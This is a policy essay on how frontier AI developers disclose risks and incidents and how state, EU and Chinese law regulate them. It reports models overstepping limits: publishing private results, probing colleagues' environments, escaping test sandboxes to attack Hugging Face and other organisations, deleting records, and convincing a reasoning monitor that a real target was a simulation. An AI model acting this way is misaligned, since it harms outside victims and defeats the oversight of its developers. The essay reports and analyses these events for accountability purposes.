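A company that announces a frighteningly capable model also advertises it. Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, wrote of AI marketing that "the more apocalyptic the better", and thought earlier disclosures had strengthened Anthropic's reputation. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the programme "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, noted that almost none of the flaws had been fixed, and objected that the company was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. The timing of the June expansion also invites suspicion. According to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026), it came a day after Anthropic revealed that it had filed paperwork for a possible stock-market listing.

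Anthropic says that publishing details of unrepaired flaws would put users at risk, and that it will publish much more once people have installed the repairs. That risk is a reason to withhold details of each flaw, but it doesn't justify headline totals that nobody can check. By November, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376. The firms confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed as real, which suggests that much of the total is real, though real flaws are often less serious than Claude's ratings imply.

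A claim of danger can be true and also good for sales. It is easier to believe when the company lets others check it or spends money acting on it. HAWK's designers withdrew their own scheme, which they would hardly have done to help Anthropic's marketing. Anthropic also played down its lattice results on the day it published them. In December the companies had the NCSC's confirmation, and they paid to move their own systems early.

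### When the head start runs out

In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. That period began this month, but one rival had such a model earlier. In September, OpenAI announced that at first only trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity abilities of Astra, which it had put in its highest risk class, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If a developer publishes the weights of such a model, people will be able to use it without Anthropic's permission.

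Critics can fairly conclude that withholding a dangerous capability only postpones the danger. Anthropic agrees that the delay is temporary and considers this the reason for Project Glasswing. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic joined OpenAI and more than 100 other companies in warning of "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". The value of the delay then depends on how many fixes people write and install before it ends.

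Companies that fix their own code have moved quickly. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to repair more than 2,100 flaws. Open-source volunteers have not kept up, and the repairs they publish protect users only once installed. Mythos Preview can find flaws and write repairs, but a person has to check the repairs. Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million for use of the model and $4 million for groups that support open-source work. Since maintainers had repaired only 12 percent of the reported flaws by November, more of that money should probably have gone to the people who do the repairs.

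## What goes undisclosed while a model is used only inside the company?

Staff at a frontier developer often use a new model for weeks or months before anyone outside knows it exists. During that time the public can't see what work the model does, which safeguards the company has removed for testing, or what has gone wrong. Apollo Research studied this stage in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) and acknowledged that little public information exists about how companies organise it. Apollo also warned that legal rules meant to control the most serious risks might not cover a model that a company never sells.

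### Why duties tied to release come too late

Most of developers' promises take effect when a model reaches the public. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists three ways internal use differs from public use. The company may set the model up differently, it gives the model privileged access to the company's systems, and it uses the model for work where mistakes matter more.

Suppose a model sometimes writes code with a subtle flaw. Customers who use it will run into bugs and complain, and the developer will probably repair the model. But if the developer's own researchers use it to write the software that trains and tests its successor, the flaw may affect every later model, and only a few colleagues could notice.

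Developers now use their models for much of their internal coding. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer. OpenAI reported that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had grown a hundredfold over six months. Neither figure measures how much control people have given up, since staff can still review what a model writes, but careful review gets harder as the volume grows. An overly persistent model might also weaken a check that keeps it from finishing its task. Such a change is hard to spot in research, where nobody knows the right answer beforehand.

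Internal use has advantages. The users are few, the company knows who they are, and it can quickly take the model away from them. During internal use, for instance, OpenAI found that its model for long tasks would publish its test results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, despite an instruction to keep them private. A company that went straight to public release would be taking a bigger risk.

OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident on July 20, 2026, at least ten weeks after it happened. In May it had publicised the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning any misbehaviour. Before giving the model back to staff, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything the monitoring missed as low in severity. One of these low-severity cases was a failed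 attempt, without good reason, to get into other employees' computing environments. Some outsiders might have rated that case as more severe, but they had no part in the decision.

### Tests that reached the outside world

In the summer of 2026, several developers revealed that models under test had broken into real organisations' systems. Testers often remove safeguards, so a thorough evaluation of dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous if the test environment isn't sealed.

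| Incident | When it happened | When the public heard | How it came out | Developer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | July 16 from Hugging Face, July 21 from OpenAI | The victim announced it first | Models got around controls during a test with reduced safeguards |
| Three incidents with Claude models | April 2026 at the earliest | July 30 | Anthropic searched its old test records | At first, mainly a misconfigured test; later, reckless models as well |
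| A fourth incident with a Claude model | January 2026 | September | Anthropic found it while gathering records for METR | A misconfigured test |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | September 20, 2026 | Within a week | OpenAI reported it | A gap in its network restrictions |

Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose model was responsible (Willison, 2026). It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said the models were its own and named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". At the end of August, OpenAI specified in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that a research model only its staff could use had been mainly responsible.

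Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time.

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. It found three incidents the next day, told the three affected organisations on July 27 and published on July 30. In the most serious case, a model got into a company's database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed.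 Anthropic managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

Publication came quickly, a week after discovery, but the earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found the fourth incident about seven months after it happened, because its first search had missed some of the records. A disclosure deadline that runs from discovery would not have helped the victims during those months. They needed someone to read the records as the tests ran, and Anthropic accepted that this would have revealed the problem sooner.

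Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had also hacked an outside system, and blamed a mistake by an independent testing company, according to an article republished by Rep. Lieu's office. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* identifies the company as Irregular, which had also run the environment in Anthropic's first three cases. Frenkel and colleagues list Google among the companies that had reported such attacks by the end of September. When developers share a contractor, a developer that doesn't disclose a faulty test leaves the others exposed to the same fault.

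Misconfiguration explains how the models reached the internet, but not everything they did there. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorized actions in tests where it had deliberately given models internet access, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of these actions and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

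Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and seemed to believe it. In its September assessment, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the target was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. In September Anthropic also disclosed that the damage included deleted records, which it had not mentioned in July.

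Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. One type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A company can therefore report in good faith that its monitoring found nothing when an incident has in fact occurred.

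### OpenAI's pauses

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it announced this the same day. This is a good example of a developer warning the public about a danger before release without giving attackers anything they could use.

Eleven days later, OpenAI revealed that it had paused some training for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published by OpenAI, names the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as the two developments that made the work more urgent. However, according to Fortune (2026), the company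 told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The pause fits OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires safeguards for Critical models even during development. OpenAI tightened its controls when it only suspected that Astra had reached that level, which is stricter than the framework requires. The new monitoring alone adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

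Under the August rules, staff alerted to a likely breach of a critical security boundary were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. On September 20, an agent that was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web reached a public chatbot and asked for help with its task. A reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

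The 30-minute rule covered training with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it very probably applied to this run. If it did, OpenAI missed its own deadline by two hours, about a month after announcing it. The harm was slight because the agent had only asked a chatbot some questions. OpenAI still stopped training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models until October 1, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

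### The rules for internal use

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI explained how it now handles models that the public cannot use. It trains frontier models with no live internet access and tests the containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors all internal uses in which a model has tools.

The safety review before staff can use a model matters because the model then gets much more access. Employees can let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to Chinese technology site ITHome's summary of the document.

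OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The safety case for the September training run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was false. Writing such assumptions down lets everyone see which one failed after an incident and look for other runs that depend on it.

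OpenAI's rules still leave gaps on internal use. Its guidelines of September 29 covered only reinforcement learning and left out internal deployment. They also called safety cases "an aspirational north star", because the company doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the risk process covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. The November rules go further and require a review before staff use a model. But the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, so the group may not look at every model.

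OpenAI now also has a central control room that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would not have prevented all of the delay in September, because some of it came from people being unsure whether to give the order.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can best check an incident when it leaves traces on someone else's computers. Hugging Face had its own records of the attack, so OpenAI could not have denied it for long. A pause in training leaves no such traces and takes no product away, so customers would not have known about either pause if OpenAI had kept quiet. Outsiders also would not see a safety review done before staff use a model unless the company disclosed it. The AI Safety Index found that outside testing at OpenAI had followed broad internal use.

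The public depends on the few outsiders whom companies let in for most of this information. OpenAI allowed METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack. Their report revealed how large the attack was, though they called their investigation brief. Anthropic has since given METR an initial eight weeks to investigate its four incidents, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also allows its employees to share confidential information with METR.

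The assessors who started work at OpenAI in November are examining how the company uses its models internally. Apollo has a team of six there for four months. According to Mowshowitz, one of the claims it will examine is that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert the company's intentions while staff were using them. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

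In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, thinks the arrangement falls far short of that. She told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

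A more serious restriction in Apollo's terms is that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who fears retaliation therefore cannot use them as a confidential channel.

### What secrecy protects, and what it costs

Developers have good reasons to keep some internal work private, such as protecting their training methods from spies and rivals. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a conference room for executives, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

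Incident reports can also expose the victims. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked, and published only the one from the Mythos 5 case. Altman said it was up to other companies whether to disclose the flaws that OpenAI's agents had found there, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*.

Early findings may also be wrong. Anthropic now thinks its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, and it attributes the mistake to its wish to publish quickly. Waiting until September would have avoided the error but left other developers without a warning to check their own tests, so publishing early and correcting the account later was the better choice.

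The greatest harm from secrecy was that developers missed warnings from one another. Anthropic looked for its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one. If OpenAI had waited ten weeks to disclose it, as it did with the GitHub incident, Anthropic might have kept running misconfigured tests until the end of September. Any developer that found such a problem earlier in the year and said nothing denied others the same chance to look for their own.

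Information kept from the public is also not necessarily secure. Mediafax, citing a Reuters investigation, reports that many OpenAI employees could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems. Independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and that the company at first ignored their reports.

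These reasons for secrecy mostly justify withholding details, such as how a model escaped or how the company trained it. They rarely justify hiding that an escape happened, how serious it was, or how long the company took to notice.

### Employees who speak up

When a company doesn't disclose a problem and no assessor finds it, the public will hear of it only if an employee speaks out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised, dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

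The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks of AI come from legal activity. They asked companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked them not to enforce bans on criticism about risks, or punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. Some states have since passed protections for AI whistleblowers, and OpenAI has published a policy on how employees can raise concerns.

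Employees can now criticise their companies more freely than the 2024 agreements allowed. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad he was allowed to say so.

Unwelcome research may be harder to publish than an opinion. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*, citing Wired, reports that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team left in 2025 because they thought the company had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was drifting from real research towards advocacy for its employer. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that a company that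 releases AI should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects.

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on the company's own inquiry. Both said OpenAI had objected to how they communicated with outside safety groups. Korbak wrote that "talking to METR was my job" and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said the company had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

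OpenAI denied punishing anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The three had sent OpenAI's safety leadership a letter urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

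Nobody outside OpenAI can tell who is right, because the company holds the evidence. A company targeted by spies must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets. But if it doesn't explain what they did wrong, their colleagues can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, expected the dismissals to discourage others from speaking, whatever the truth turned out to be.

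Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to cut off METR. OpenAI has not done so, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on November 16 included METR as one of four organisations. But METR will find it harder to learn whether OpenAI's remaining staff now tell it less than Korbak did.

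## What does the law now require?

Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, a practice that was previously voluntary. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. The European Union can impose much larger fines and order a model off the market. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, mainly to control the content the chatbot produces.

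### One release under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining a million billion operations a second, would pass that threshold in under 12 days. The full set of duties applies only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

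A developer above both limits must describe in its published framework how it handles ten matters, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards that go with them, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of internal use. The law doesn't set the thresholds or choose the tests. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

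The framework must address "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. California's threshold for deaths is much lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, where deaths count as severe harm only if they number in the thousands.

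Staff then begin to use the model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential, so they give the state some information about internal use that the public doesn't get. But a model can go from first internal use to outside customers between two summaries. Anthropic's staff had used Claude Mythos Preview for only six weeks when the company announced it.

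By the day of release, the developer must publish a transparency report. A system card counts as one if it has the required contents. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

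This deadline closes a gap in the voluntary promises, which had allowed Google to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the release. SB 53 also has no exception for models that a company calls experimental. It applies once a company makes a frontier model available for others to use, unless the main purpose of doing so is to develop or evaluate the model, so it covers many restricted releases.

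If something goes wrong, the developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only four kinds of event count:

- someone tampers with or steals the weights, and this leads to death or injury;
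- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits this list badly. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion. It would probably count only if OpenAI's models had deceived OpenAI itself, and the law exempts deception during a test designed to provoke it. A month later, OpenAI asked for a broader law that would require developers to monitor models in training and testing for incidents that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

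SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They can report a substantial danger or a breach of the law to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to act. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports with its directors every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation needs to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

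The list of people to whom these employees may report does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so this part of the law would not clearly have protected OpenAI's researchers for talking to METR.

Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework, fails to file a required report or publishes a misleading statement about its compliance faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in under an hour, so the fine alone won't deter many launches. Several violations would add up, though, and a lawsuit could worry investors. The law gives no official the power to block a release.

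### "Trust but verify"

SB 53 lets companies write the rules they must follow. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that if lawmakers act too early, they may fix bad rules in place, because AI changes so quickly, but if they wait for better evidence, society may suffer serious harm in the meantime. SB 53 therefore trusts companies, which have most of the expertise, to choose their methods and publish the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and lawmakers can use what they learn to write better rules later. Their title phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned.

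One contributor to the Carnegie report now works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports, and another has joined Anthropic.

Supporters of light regulation like the approach too. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* favours disclosure over fixed technical requirements or government approval before release, because disclosure leaves companies room to experiment. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which compares the three state laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

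Critics object that transparency doesn't oblige anyone to fix a problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that a company could find a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. The company must, however, follow its own framework, so it is bound by any promise there to add safeguards in those circumstances. But the company decides whether to make that promise and how firmly to word it.

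A developer that makes a precise safety commitment takes a legal risk that a developer with a vague one avoids. Suppose one developer writes that it will not release a model that scores above 50 on a test of weapons knowledge, and another writes that it will "consider appropriate measures" in the same case. If both release models that score 60, the first has broken the law, but the second has complied as long as someone there considered the matter, even though both models pose the same danger to the public.

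The "verify" half is also weaker than the slogan suggests. The Office of Emergency Services reads the reports it receives and the Attorney General can go to court, but SB 53 doesn't require them or anyone else outside the company to test a model. In September 2026 California passed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires a developer to hire one, though an audit can help a company limit its liability if its AI does harm. In November a panel Newsom convened recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

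### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that the company's own framework appeared to require. Such a release would have been at most a broken promise before 2026, but it was now potentially a violation punishable by a fine.

OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It argued that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously,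 and that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

Under SB 53, a company accused of making a misleading statement about its compliance has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The provision on failing to follow a framework contains no such defence. OpenAI's sincere belief about what it meant by its framework could therefore help defend its statements but might not excuse the missing safeguards. A court would first have to decide what the framework required, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether to go by the ordinary meaning of the words or by what the company meant when it wrote them.

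The duty to comply will mean very little if courts accept a company's later account of what it intended its framework to mean. Holding companies to the plain words also carries a risk, because lawyers will then advise them to write vaguer frameworks. The first danger seems worse, because readers can at least see that a framework is vague before the model is released.

No official ruling on the complaint has become public. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and not violate it or lie about it.

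Companies have since begun to separate the framework they use to satisfy the law from the one they present as their main safety policy. The Midas Project made its second complaint against OpenAI, about missing risk tiers, under the framework OpenAI wrote for regulators in May. Calvin has criticised Anthropic for starting this practice. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Calvin thinks Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment. Companies may understandably not want to risk a fine over every ambitious sentence in their main policy, but separating the two documents makes the more ambitious promises voluntary again.

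### A lawsuit under older laws

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes hundreds of agents attacking the site for about two and a half days. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

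The case rests on California's much older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Unlike SB 53's penalty provision, these laws let the state ask a judge to order a company to change how it tests its models. But legislators did not write them with AI in mind, so a judge will have to decide what counts as adequate protection for a frontier model in testing.

The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, had served a subpoena in September. His office complained that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions about other incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. Other developers' models also broke into outside systems in 2026, so OpenAI's objection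 has some force, but it has less bearing on whether the company's own precautions were good enough.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than SB 53, but the final version is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

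The amendments to New York's RAISE Act adopted California's $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out. New York will still require developers to report incidents sooner than California does, within 72 hours instead of 15 days.

The state is also setting up an office within its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, to oversee the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the office can write rules. That may turn out to be the most important difference, because New York could add detail to the duties without passing another law.

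Illinois passed the third such law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), in July 2026. It is the first to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce them.

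Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the Illinois law's disclosure and whistleblower duties take effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties a year later. So no American state will require an outside check of a frontier developer's framework before 2028. Even then, a company that never set a useful threshold will pass its audit, because an auditor can only catch a company that ignores the threshold it set.

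### Cost, fragmentation and the federal government

Opponents of state laws worry that developers will face fifty sets of rules. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, urged Congress to set one national policy and warned in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that states were importing European-style regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, makes a constitutional argument in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. It argues that some state proposals would impose significant costs on out-of-state developers, often with unclear benefits for the state's own residents, and notes that states proposed more than 1,000 AI laws in a single year.

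That number includes every kind of AI bill, and the objection is much weaker against the frontier laws. New York rewrote its act to match California's, and Illinois modelled its act on both. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers consider the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. The revenue test also spares small companies most of the cost, and a developer that already publishes a framework and system cards has done much of what the laws require. Some duplication remains, such as two deadlines for reporting the same incident to two agencies. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing the state to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead, if that rule is at least as strict.

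There is no such federal law yet. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law; Congress would have to override it or a court would have to strike it down. Two attempts in Congress to override state AI laws had already failed when the White House published its own proposal in March 2026, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026).

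The three state laws still stood in early December 2026. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin said he had heard in Washington that an override was "basically off the table" for the rest of the congressional session, and he thought a court challenge was the bigger risk.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so notification can come before training has finished.

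The developer then has four main duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion. The second duty goes further than SB 53, because a developer in Europe has to reduce a serious risk whether or not it has promised to.

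The Act is vague about how to do these things, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control;
- harmful manipulation.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four. Like developers in California, signatories write a framework, but they also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they put it on the market. They must also let independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. Incident reports are due within two to 15 days, with the shortest deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

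The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs has a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, and must prove its compliance another way. Mistral never published the framework it promised at Seoul. Under the Code most documents go to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only where necessary, so Mistral could meet this duty without making anything public.

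The duties began to apply to new models on August 2, 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025 were mainly meant to delay a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses such as hiring.

With these powers, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It doesn't approve models in advance, so it would normally act after people had started using them.

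### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general chatbots.

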